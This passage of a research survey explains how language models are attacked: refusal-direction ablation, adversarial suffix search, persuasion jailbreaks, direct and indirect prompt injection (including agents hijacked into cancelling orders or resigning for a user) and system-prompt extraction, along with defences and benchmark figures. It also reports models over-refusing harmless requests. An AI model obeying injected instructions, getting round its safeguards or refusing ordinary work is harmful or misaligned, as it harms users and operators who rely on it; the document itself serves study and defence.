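Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that controls refusal in 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations at the template tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. They then subtracted one average from the other:

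r = (mean activation, harmful) − (mean activation, harmless).

This gives a candidate for each layer and token position. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate examples while changing little else. With r̂ as the same direction scaled to length one, they made two changes to an activation v:

- v′ = v − (r̂ · v) r̂ removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction.
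- v′ = v + r pushes the activation toward the harmful average.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction made refusals much rarer and unsafe answers more common. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely affected most scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the drop in refusals wasn't due to general damage to the models.

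A user can't edit a model's activations directly, but the prompt determines them. If refusal depends on such a small part of the model's activity, a prompt can prevent refusal by disrupting only that part, leaving the model's understanding of the request intact.

Later work has found that refusal is more varied inside a model than Arditi and colleagues' title implies, though a fairly small set of controls still governs it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds and those made because the model lacks an ability. Each kind has its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing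 harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

They were also unsure what their direction represents, and suggested that it might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues separated the two in 2025. They found a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, so they don't work by disguising the request from the model.

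### Searching for a compliant opening

Attackers can use a program to find jailbreaks instead of writing them by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced a widely copied method, in which the program searches for a suffix, a string to append to the request.

The attacker's real aim is a complete harmful answer that a judge would accept. That is a poor target for a search, because nearly every candidate fails and a failure gives no hint of how close it came. As Qi and colleagues explain, such attacks instead raise the probability of a compliant opening. For a request x and a chosen opening a₁…aₘ, such as "Sure, here is", the program looks for the suffix s that maximises

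log π(a₁…aₘ | x, s) = Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | x, s, a₁…aᵢ₋₁).

Every candidate suffix now gets a numerical score, so the program can keep small improvements. The substitute target is useful because refusals depend heavily on the first few words of the answer. If the model explains the card trick whenever its answer starts with "Sure, here is", the search only has to find a suffix that produces those words. Sometimes the model writes the opening and then refuses anyway, so a suffix can score high even though the attack fails.

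The resulting suffixes often look like nonsense because the objective contains no term for readability. Almost all possible token sequences are gibberish, so an unconstrained search will usually end on one. Safety training is unlikely to include such strings, which makes them an extreme case of mismatched generalisation.

Strange text alone isn't enough to suppress refusal, however. Arditi and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, 128 harmful requests, each on its own, with an optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the answer, the refusal direction stayed strong with the random suffix but dropped to about the level seen with harmless requests when the suffix was optimised.

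They traced the drop to attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful request, but when the optimised suffix was added, they drew on that instead.

That experiment covered one suffix on one model. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found the same pattern across a range of suffixes, and those that worked on more requests dominated attention more strongly just before the answer. Encouraging this effect during the search produced suffixes that worked on more requests. Suppressing it inside the model weakened the attacks with little loss of usefulness.

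Earlier research found that suffixes barely alter a model's representation of harmfulness, which seems to conflict with Arditi and colleagues' result. Both findings can be true if models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, as Zhao and colleagues report.

#### Transfer between models

A suffix found on an open model sometimes works on a model whose internals the attacker can't see. Researchers understand this transfer between models less well than a suffix's ability to work on many requests. A plausible explanation is that models have similar weaknesses because developers train them on overlapping text and teach them similar refusals. A search scored on several models at once would then favour suffixes that exploit those shared weaknesses.

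The attention findings don't test this explanation, since they concern what happens inside a model when a suffix already works on it. Arditi and colleagues describe transfer from open models to closed ones as unclear. Shared weaknesses wouldn't necessarily make transfer reliable, because developers use different safety data and templates.

### A theorem about behavior that training leaves behind

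Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if training makes a behavior rare without removing it, some prompt can bring it back. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. In the card-trick case, P₋ might resemble a magicians' forum where everyone freely explains how tricks work, and P₊ a discreet assistant. Safety training makes α very small.

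A prompt s changes the weights according to how well each component predicts it:

new odds of P₋ = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

Suppose the prompt consists of sentences typical of the forum. Each one is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, so it multiplies the odds in favour of P₋. After enough sentences, the model behaves almost exactly like the forum, however small α was at the start.

Any distribution can be split into two parts, so the theorem depends on what Wolf and colleagues assume about the parts. They score behavior from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and require that:

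- α is greater than zero;
- for text drawn from P₋, each further sentence distinguishes P₋ from P₊ by more than β on average, measured as a KL divergence, however much text has come before;
- the average score of P₋ never exceeds some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.

Then for any ε > 0 there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

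Because α appears inside a logarithm, reducing it helps the defender only a little. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 4.9 sentences when α is one in a billion and about 6.3 when α is a thousand times smaller. These values of α and β fall within the rough ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for LLaMA models on behaviors such as expressing anti-immigration views.

They also prove versions for more realistic settings. A system prompt that encourages good behavior increases the required length of the adversarial prompt in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the attacker has to write more to offset the model's well-behaved replies. Choosing the best of n responses adds only a term in log n to the required length.

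The formula can't estimate how hard it is to jailbreak a real product, because nobody can measure α and β in a deployed model. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the true components either, so for their experiments on Llama 2 13B chat, they fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and used it in place of P₋. Prompts sampled from the copy changed the original model's behavior after about three sentences, close to the theory's prediction. That test measured agreeableness, a personality trait very different from specialist knowledge that a developer wants to withhold.

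The proof also builds its prompt by sampling from P₋. An attacker who could do that would often have the forbidden text already. Other attackers have to find a prompt some other way, and the theorem sets no limit on how long that takes. The theorem applies to a model with fixed weights and does not cover filters, account bans or tool permissions.

The paper's abstract makes a broader claim than the theorem supports, that prompts can trigger any behavior the model has a finite probability of producing. Almost any string has some tiny probability under a language model, but the proof requires a whole component that stays bad regardless of the prompt. Qi and colleagues trained on answers that turn into refusals, which works directly against such a component because it teaches the model to recover after harmful text. Whether this training can eliminate the component is an open question.

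### Ordinary persuasion

Many jailbreaks need neither codes nor automated search. In a Wharton business school study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested appeals that psychologists have long studied in people. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all smaller, cheaper models in their makers' ranges, with reasoning switched on.

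In every conversation, the researchers asked a model how to make one of six regulated drugs or drug ingredients. For each of seven principles of persuasion, they wrote a prompt that used the principle and a control prompt that didn't. In the test of unity, for instance, the person asking was either the listener's sister or a stranger. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total. A language model graded the answers as no, partial or full compliance, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two people (a correlation of about 0.73).

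| Principle | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |
| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% |

Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. With so many conversations, the overall effect is very unlikely to be chance. The 35.3% rate isn't typical of dangerous requests, because the researchers chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. Persuasion may have much less effect on requests that a model otherwise always refuses.

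Changing the setting of a request can evidently matter as much as adding a deliberate appeal. Control prompts alone ranged from 19% to 57%, a spread of 38 points, while the strongest principle added 36 points. The control prompts at the high end included a request formatted for a computer program and one that mentioned university chemistry courses.

Commitment also has a simpler explanation. In Meincke and colleagues' example, the persuasive version starts with an easier request about a related substance, which the model answers in full. That answer stays in the context and serves as a worked example of the behavior the attacker wants. A model that continues patterns could follow it without a human-like wish to be consistent. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the results as a general ranking of the principles.

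*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, tested GPT-4o mini, an older model without reasoning. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1% over 28,000 conversations. The smaller increase in 2026 doesn't show how much reasoning helps, because the 2025 study also included an easier request, to insult the user.

Meincke and colleagues suspect that models learn these responses from human text, in which people defer to experts and return favours, and that training on human feedback then rewards agreeable answers. This explanation is close to competing objectives, but the experiment measured only the effect of persuasion, so it can't identify the cause. The model sometimes recognised the tactic in its reasoning and was still affected by it. In some conversations that used flattery, it noted that the user was trying to "butter me up".

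### Which causes hold for models of 2025 and 2026

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. This could in principle fix shallow refusal by giving the model time to consider the request, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that a reasoning model's internal activity at the start of its reasoning already strongly indicates whether it will refuse, and that later reasoning often has little influence on the outcome.

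*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a different failure in reasoning models with incomplete safety training. These models recognise a harmful request and keep a strong tendency to refuse through most of their reasoning. This tendency then drops sharply over the last few tokens, a fixed template that closes the reasoning. The two accounts differ on when the decision happens, perhaps because they concern different models, but in both, sound reasoning about a request doesn't guarantee a refusal.

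*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) goes further and concludes that refusal doesn't depend on deep reasoning at all. Its preliminary experiments switch off the neurons most important for reasoning to see whether safety also suffers. But the reported experiments use Llama-2-7b-Chat and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, neither of which was trained to reason at length before answering, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

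Shallow refusal is still the best-tested explanation, because attacks weakened when researchers made refusals deeper, but it no longer describes every model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow refusal as the normal result of safety training, but trains a model to assess a request before committing to an answer. The effect of that training is spread across the assessment and is strongest near the decision. An attacker can no longer succeed by controlling the first word of the answer, though attackers may start to target the decision instead.

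A weaker version of the refusal-direction claim also holds, with a small group of related directions instead of a single one. Researchers still use refusal directions on newer open models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts one from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with nearly the same method as Arditi and colleagues. Most of this internal evidence comes from open models with a few billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat the measurements on the largest commercial models, whose developers may train refusals differently.

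The evidence for commercial models is mostly behavioral. The persuasion results are consistent with competing objectives. Refusal rates also varied widely between control prompts as the format or setting changed, which is consistent with mismatched generalisation. These results don't test either explanation. To separate the two causes, a developer would have to train models that differ only in their objectives or safety data and attack them in the same way.

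## How a system is turned from its intended use

A model can obey all of its developer's safety rules and still fail the operator that deployed it. A library's assistant breaks no safety rule when it does a visitor's geography homework, but the library pays for work it didn't ask for. When a prompt displaces the operator's instructions, the product may also make commitments in the operator's name or take actions that nobody authorised.

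### A car for a dollar, and a vending machine

In December 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, found that its ChatGPT-based chatbot would write computer code for them. One visitor, Chris Bakke, told it to agree with anything the customer said and to call every offer legally binding. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, and the chatbot accepted. The dealership took the chatbot down, and Bakke never got the car.

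The damage was mostly embarrassment, because the chatbot could only write text. Someone at the dealership would still have had to hand over the keys, whereas an agent can carry out a bad deal itself.

An AI agent built by Andon Labs runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. In 2026 OpenAI attacked the agent with GPT-Red, an internal model trained to find prompt injections. GPT-Red practised in a simulation and then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). It got the agent to cut the price of one item to $0.50, list an expensive new item at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws, and The Hacker News (2026) adds that new safeguards are being tested.

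GPT-Red is a specialist attacker that OpenAI doesn't release, so the test is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do. But no employee had to approve the price cut or the cancellation, and one victim was a customer who had no part in the attack.

### How a model infers authority

A language model receives the operator's rules and a stranger's text in one sequence of tokens, so it has to infer who wrote each sentence and whether that person may give it instructions. It can use role markers, position and wording as clues, but an attacker often controls the wording.

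Ye and colleagues marked a model's reasoning as user text and found that wording can outweigh such markers. An early version of GPT-Red found an attack that seems to exploit this weakness. OpenAI calls it "Fake Chain-of-Thought", after the usual name for a model's written-out reasoning. The Hacker News reports that the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1.

Developers can't solve the problem by training a model to ignore every command in an email or web page, because many of those commands are legitimate. A colleague may email to ask for a reply by Friday, and a user may tell an agent to do whatever her manager asks in an email. A user who writes "Deal with my inbox" gives her emails some authority, but the model has to guess how much.

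### An email's path through the library assistant

In the earlier example of the stranger's email, most of the text looks like an ordinary note about the reading group. The order to announce that the group is closing is a single sentence addressed to any AI assistant.

1. The email arrives. It has no suspicious link or attachment, so the spam filter lets it through.
2. The next morning, a visitor asks the assistant for news about the reading group. She doesn't know that the email exists.
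3. The model writes a request to open recent messages about the group. The program that runs the tool checks its permissions and approves the request, because the assistant is allowed to read the public inbox.
4. The program copies the email into the context under the tool label. The stranger's sentence is now in the same sequence as the library's rules.
5. The model begins its answer. It could write that the group has closed. It could also write that an outside email makes this claim while the library's own page still lists the next meeting. Its training favours the second answer, but a sentence that sounds like an official notice favours the first.
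6. If the model announces the closure, the screen that looks for the door code finds nothing to block. The visitor reads a false statement in the library's name and has no sign that a stranger wrote it.

The ordinary software all worked correctly, so the outcome depended on the model's judgement at step 5. The permissions did limit the damage. If the assistant had also been able to send email, it might have written a second tool request and told every member of the group not to come.

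The stranger could also leave out the command and write only that the group has closed. A model that never follows instructions in emails might still repeat the claim as news. Separating instructions from data wouldn't prevent this, because the model would be believing the email rather than obeying it.

OpenAI used an automated attacker to find a more serious case in its own product, the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. As The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes it, an attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office message, the agent comes across the email, treats the instructions as authoritative and resigns on the user's behalf. OpenAI then updated the agent, which now detects this attempt and asks the user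 what to do.

### From goal hijacking to indirect injection

Perez and Ribeiro (2022) gave an early systematic account of these attacks in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They called it "goal hijacking" when an attacker makes a model abandon its assigned task and print a phrase the attacker chose. They took 35 prompts for simple applications, such as correcting grammar, and put the attacker's text where the user's input would go. Against the strongest GPT-3 model they tested, hijacking worked about 59% of the time, and attempts to make the model reveal its instructions worked about 24% of the time.

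*Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone other than the user can attack a language model without talking to it. The researchers placed instructions in material that an application would later retrieve, a method they named indirect prompt injection. One target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the web page a user had open. Text hidden on that page could change what the chatbot tried to do in the conversation. In a test application that handled email, an injected message could make the assistant forward it to other people.

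Indirect injection makes the user a victim. It also lets an attacker write one page and reach everyone whose assistant reads it, without knowing who they are. Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks were possible but didn't measure how often they worked.

### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Suppose the library's catalogue inserts whatever a visitor types into a command:

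find books where author = '[visitor's text]'

A visitor can type a quotation mark, which ends the author's name early, and then add a command. The database runs this second command because nothing marks it as coming from a visitor.

Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which they send the command first, with a blank for the author's name. The database works out the structure of the command before it receives the name, so nothing in the name can change that structure. If a visitor types a command instead of a name, the database searches for it as a name and finds no books by that author.

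Prompt injection and SQL injection have a similar cause: a program mixes trusted instructions with untrusted text. In his post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C objects that the comparison leads people to expect a similar solution. A language model doesn't set the structure of its instructions before it reads the data.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that has privileges and can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. He thinks a language model is inherently confusable, so some risk will remain whatever designers do. He concludes that an application that can't tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model.

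### Measuring and teaching the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model distinguishes the two. Let g(s, d) be the model's distribution over responses when s is the instruction and d is the data. Let x be a probe, a short extra instruction that can go in either place. The separation score is the average of

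D( g(s + x, d), g(s, d + x) )

over many combinations of s, d and x, where D measures how much two distributions differ. A model that executes the probe wherever it appears will respond similarly both times and score low.

Nobody can compute these distributions in full for a real model, so they also defined a version based on counting. Each probe has a short, telltale answer. For example, the task might be to summarise an email about parking, and the probe might ask what colour a ripe banana is. If "yellow" appears in the response, the model has probably followed the probe. The practical score is

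(cases where the model follows the probe as an instruction but not as data) / (cases where it follows the probe as an instruction).

Dividing by the second number keeps a model from scoring well merely because it can't answer the probes.

GPT-4 scored only about 20% on a set of more than 9,000 such cases, meaning that it followed the probe inside the data in roughly four out of five cases where it could follow the probe at all. Some much smaller models scored higher, so more capable models were not necessarily better at separation. The probes were plain, harmless requests, with no disguise or pressure.

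The test may be too strict, however. Zverev and colleagues put the task in the system prompt and the data in the user's message, but developers train chat models to answer questions in user messages. A model that mentions the banana may be trying to help the user. A low score is therefore stronger evidence of a weak boundary between instructions and data than of a model that attackers can easily hijack. The usual remedies, prompt wording and fine-tuning, either barely improved separation or made the models less useful.

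OpenAI's approach was to teach the model a ranking. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, put system messages first, user messages second, and the model's own earlier outputs and tool results below them. They created two kinds of training examples:

- When instructions are compatible, the researchers take a combined request, such as "recommend three detective novels in Welsh without revealing the endings", and split it between the ranks. The model learns to give the same answer as it would to the whole request.
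- When instructions conflict, the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. For the library's email, the target would be the answer that the model would give if the stranger's sentence weren't there.

This training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness by up to 63%, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system prompt. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30% even though the training data contained no jailbreaks, which suggests the model learned something more general than a list of attacks.

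The model also became too cautious, sometimes refusing harmless requests that resembled attacks, such as innocent questions about its system message. The test questions were deliberately similar to attacks, so ordinary users would have met the problem less often. Guo and colleagues later wrote tasks that penalise such needless refusals.

### The GPT-6 Sol figures

News reports in October 2026 put the robustness of GPT-6 Sol, the model for ChatGPT's paying users, at 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card, or safety report, published on 7 October with a section on prompt injection. 鲍's Chinese-language article about the card, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, describes the first figure as the result of an instruction hierarchy test and gives 99.79% and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, the model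 for free users.

GPT-6 Sol thus failed about 0.01% of the time on the first test and 2.87% on the second, a difference of nearly 300 times. OpenAI's previous generation had a similar gap. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. The failure rates for indirect attacks were:

| | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 |
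|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 2.87% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 4.20% |

If OpenAI used the same indirect test for both generations, Sol improved by about a quarter and Luna got worse, so a newer model is not always safer.

The two tests use different attacks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of moving the same sentence from a user's message to an email, though it is consistent with the mechanism. In a direct attack, the user openly contradicts a higher-ranking rule, and the model can often refuse the whole request. In an indirect attack, the model can't just reject the email, because it has to answer the user from the email while ignoring one sentence in it.

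The 2.87% figure describes attacks designed to succeed, so it doesn't mean that about one in 35 ordinary emails would hijack the model. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because a text that fails once will probably fail again, and one that works may work repeatedly.

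Results also depend heavily on which attacks the tester chooses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the versions released in August, includes a test of known injection attacks hidden in tool results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000, the maximum, but an operator cannot conclude from that result alone that the model would resist other attacks.

OpenAI ran all these tests itself. 鲍 reports that the October injection tests used the GPT-Red method, which OpenAI had already used to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. A model may do better against the kinds of attack it trained on than against new ones. The figures also no longer describe OpenAI's newest model, as the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

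### Whether training can close the gap

The case for training is that it keeps working. According to Help Net Security, GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures on OpenAI's hardest direct injection test as the company's best model of four months earlier, without refusing more harmless requests. The success rate of Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks fell from above 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, though even a few per cent would be high for an attack that OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its flagship from September, as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

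Some evidence also comes from outside the companies. Willison describes a public challenge to get a secret out of an email agent that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. He takes this as a sign that AI companies' training has made injection much harder.

If David C is right, however, no amount of training can guarantee protection against prompt injection the way parameterised queries do against SQL injection. OpenAI partly agrees, having acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be eliminated and called deterministic guarantees "challenging", as The Decoder reports.

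The architectural argument rules out a guarantee of that kind, but it doesn't show that failures must stay common. A model could in principle learn to give almost no authority to text under a tool label, since the label is part of the input sequence. But tests can't establish that it has learned this for every possible text, because there are too many to try.

Researchers can also change the architecture. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the numerical representation of every data token before the model processes it. This marks each token as data, so the model doesn't have to rely on a marker earlier in the sequence. The method improved the separation of instructions from data without reducing general performance, but it doesn't guarantee that separation because the model still has to learn what the rotation means.

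Safeguards outside a model can add to its protection against attacks. In tests of browser agents, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without added safeguards and never in 129 scenarios with them, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. One safeguard scans incoming text for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. Even if the scenarios were a fair random sample, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. Without the safeguards, attacks succeeded less often against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 than against Opus 5, at 0.93%.

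Attackers can go through the software around a model, so even perfect separation inside the model wouldn't secure an agent. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in about ten days in July 2026. One team, Manifold Security, showed that another browser extension could forge a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's email, documents and calendar, because Claude for Chrome never checked whether the click was real. That attack needed no adversarial text, so better training against injection wouldn't have stopped it.

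Attackers can combine conventional security flaws with an attack that hijacks the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test in which a US government team found two such flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The flaws at first seemed impossible to exploit, but when the team added an attack that hijacked the agent, the full chain worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

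For now, operators have reason to use the better-trained models and still assume that an injection will occasionally work. Even after the 6,000 failed attempts, Willison advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026) describes Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI offers to some business and education customers of ChatGPT. The mode uses fixed rules to switch off certain tools, and it limits browsing to stored copies of pages so that a hijacked model can't send a request to an attacker's website.

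## How confidential information is drawn out

Confidential information can get into a model's answer from its context, its weights, or the files and accounts it can open with tools. The library's door code is in the context, as part of the system prompt. A stranger's phone number may be in the weights if it appeared in the training text. An email agent can fetch private messages that were in neither place when the conversation began. The attacker has to work out whether the answer is real, because a model can invent a convincing secret.

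### The system prompt

In February 2023, days after Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu got it to print the instructions that came before his first message. They included the chatbot's internal code name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing it. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the instructions were genuine.

Attackers rarely get that kind of confirmation. To measure how often extraction works, researchers need to attack prompts they already know, as Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) did in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*. They took 853 test prompts from three public collections and gave them to 11 models as secret instructions. Their attack was a set of 105 short requests to repeat the conversation, five written by hand and the rest reworded by GPT-4. They sent each request in a new conversation. Attacking one prompt cost less than a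 dollar, even on GPT-4, where they used only the 15 best requests.

They scored the attacker's guess g against the true prompt p in two ways:

- Exact match: every sentence of p appears word for word in g.
- Approximate match: |LCS(p, g)| / |p| ≥ 0.9.

LCS is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, so an approximate match means that at least 90% of the prompt leaked. Averaged over the three collections, the results for five of the models were:

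| Model | Exact match | Approximate match |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 48.7% | 67.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 86.0% |
| Vicuna 1.3, 33B | 69.0% | 93.5% |
| Llama-2-chat, 70B | 59.6% | 95.2% |

Alpaca-7B, the weakest model in the table, was also the hardest to extract prompts from. Some of the others use special markers to separate the system prompt from the user's text, which didn't protect them. But the models had no instructions to keep their prompts private, so the experiment mostly measured how readily they repeat ordinary text.

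The attacker can't compute either score, because he doesn't have p. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second model to rate each guess by how well it agreed with the other guesses for the same prompt, because invented prompts tend to differ from one attempt to the next. When the second model's confidence was at least 90%, it was right more than 90% of the time on most of the models they reported.

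The researchers then tried real products, asking for the instructions in another language. Bing Chat's prompt told it to refuse to discuss its rules. A request in English failed, but one in Japanese worked. The prompts extracted from Claude 3 in several languages were consistent with each other but lacked three sentences from the version an Anthropic employee had published nine days earlier. The researchers suspected that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime, which is plausible, but nobody outside the company could check.

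#### What newer measurements add

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a 100% success rate against 41 commercial models. They counted an extraction as successful if the answers from repeated attempts had an average similarity of at least 0.7. By their own grading, only one extraction (2%), from Grok, was verbatim. Another 29% contained detailed rules, and 68% contained little beyond the model's identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and harmless.

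Consistency is also weaker evidence here than it was in 2023, because a model can evidently repeat a falsehood consistently. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never gave the right one however the researchers asked. The researchers also reached the models through a programming interface, where the customer normally supplies the system prompt. Some models may therefore have had little or no system prompt to reveal, and may have described how they had been trained to behave instead.

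The method recovers real prompts in at least some cases. The prompt it extracted from Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had published, and the prompt from Gemini CLI, a Google programming agent, had a similarity of 0.872 to the one in its source code.

In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues planted known prompts in four leading models and tested whether instructions could protect them. Average similarity between the extracted text and the true prompt was 0.719 with no protection and 0.676 with a plain order not to reveal the prompt, like the library's order to keep its staff notes private. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with the order than without it. A long description of known extraction techniques lowered the average to 0.587.

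Long system prompts are harder to steal than short ones. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a simple attack on 150 prompts, from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. The attack recovered less from longer and more structured prompts, and less still when the software hid everything except the final answer. Their own attack, which rebuilds a prompt one part at a time, recovered 31% of the important terms on average, compared with 20% for the best earlier method. These tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

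Their paper also shows how similarity scores can mislead. The true instruction tells an agent to read the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A reconstruction that tells the agent to refuse each of these tasks scored 84% on a common measure of word overlap, while one that got the task right but used a different format scored only 27%.

#### Whether a system prompt is a secret at all

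Many small companies rent a model from a large developer, write a prompt for it and sell the result, so a competitor with the same prompt can sell nearly the same product. Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker can also work out which model a service uses. They compared each service's answers with those of six candidate models given the extracted prompt, and identified the right model for 72% of 60 simulated services.

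A leaked prompt may also help with further attacks. Zheng and colleagues describe extraction as reconnaissance, since a prompt can contain the exceptions under which a model will answer a sensitive question. Li and colleagues found that adding text extracted by even the worst method raised the success rate of a later injection by 6.67%. But they also changed the injection's wording when they added the text, so the extracted prompt may not account for the whole increase.

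OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* takes the opposite view, advising operators not to consider the prompt a secret or use it as a security control. If a leaked prompt exposes a password or a rule about who may see which records, the mistake was to put the password there or to let a language model enforce the rule. Keeping the exact wording private wouldn't help much, because people can work out many of the rules by using the product and watching what it refuses.

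Anthropic publishes its own prompts, says that techniques for making Claude reveal them are not cybersecurity risks, and doesn't intend to prevent such techniques. This position is easier for Anthropic than for most operators, because Anthropic sells access to the model and loses little when people read the instructions.

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked system prompts, finds that they consist mainly of operational detail, with much less about values or refusals. A company may have good commercial reasons to keep that detail private. The evidence suggests that the company can make copying slower and less exact, but shouldn't build anything that fails if the text gets out.

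By that standard, the door code should never have been in the library's prompt. Training has made models much better at protecting confidential information. OpenAI reports that GPT-5-Mini scored 0.99 on a test based on Gandalf, a game in which players try to get a password out of a model. On TensorTrust, based on another game of attack and defence, extra training raised its score from 0.86 to 0.94 when the system message contained the rule and the user's message contained the attack. Such scores may be good enough for a list of preferred greetings, but not for a door code, because a thief can try many times and needs to get the code only once. The assistant doesn't need the code to answer questions about opening hours, so the library can move it to a staff page where ordinary software checks who is logged in.

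### Training data

Deleting a secret from the prompt doesn't protect it if the model learned it in training. Models mostly learn general patterns, but they also memorise some passages and can reproduce them word for word. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), a paper on privacy harms, lists conditions that studies have linked to more memorisation or easier extraction: duplicated passages, rare or unique sequences, larger models, and longer prompts. Some earlier estimates put the memorised share of training sequences between 0.1% and 10%, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). That range is too wide to establish whether a model has memorised a particular passage.

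In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. A match that long is unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if a model that had never seen the passage had a 50% chance of getting each token right, its chance of getting all 50 would be 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵.

The classic attack doesn't require access to the training data. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that 604 of them were in the training data. Some contained the names and contact details of real people.

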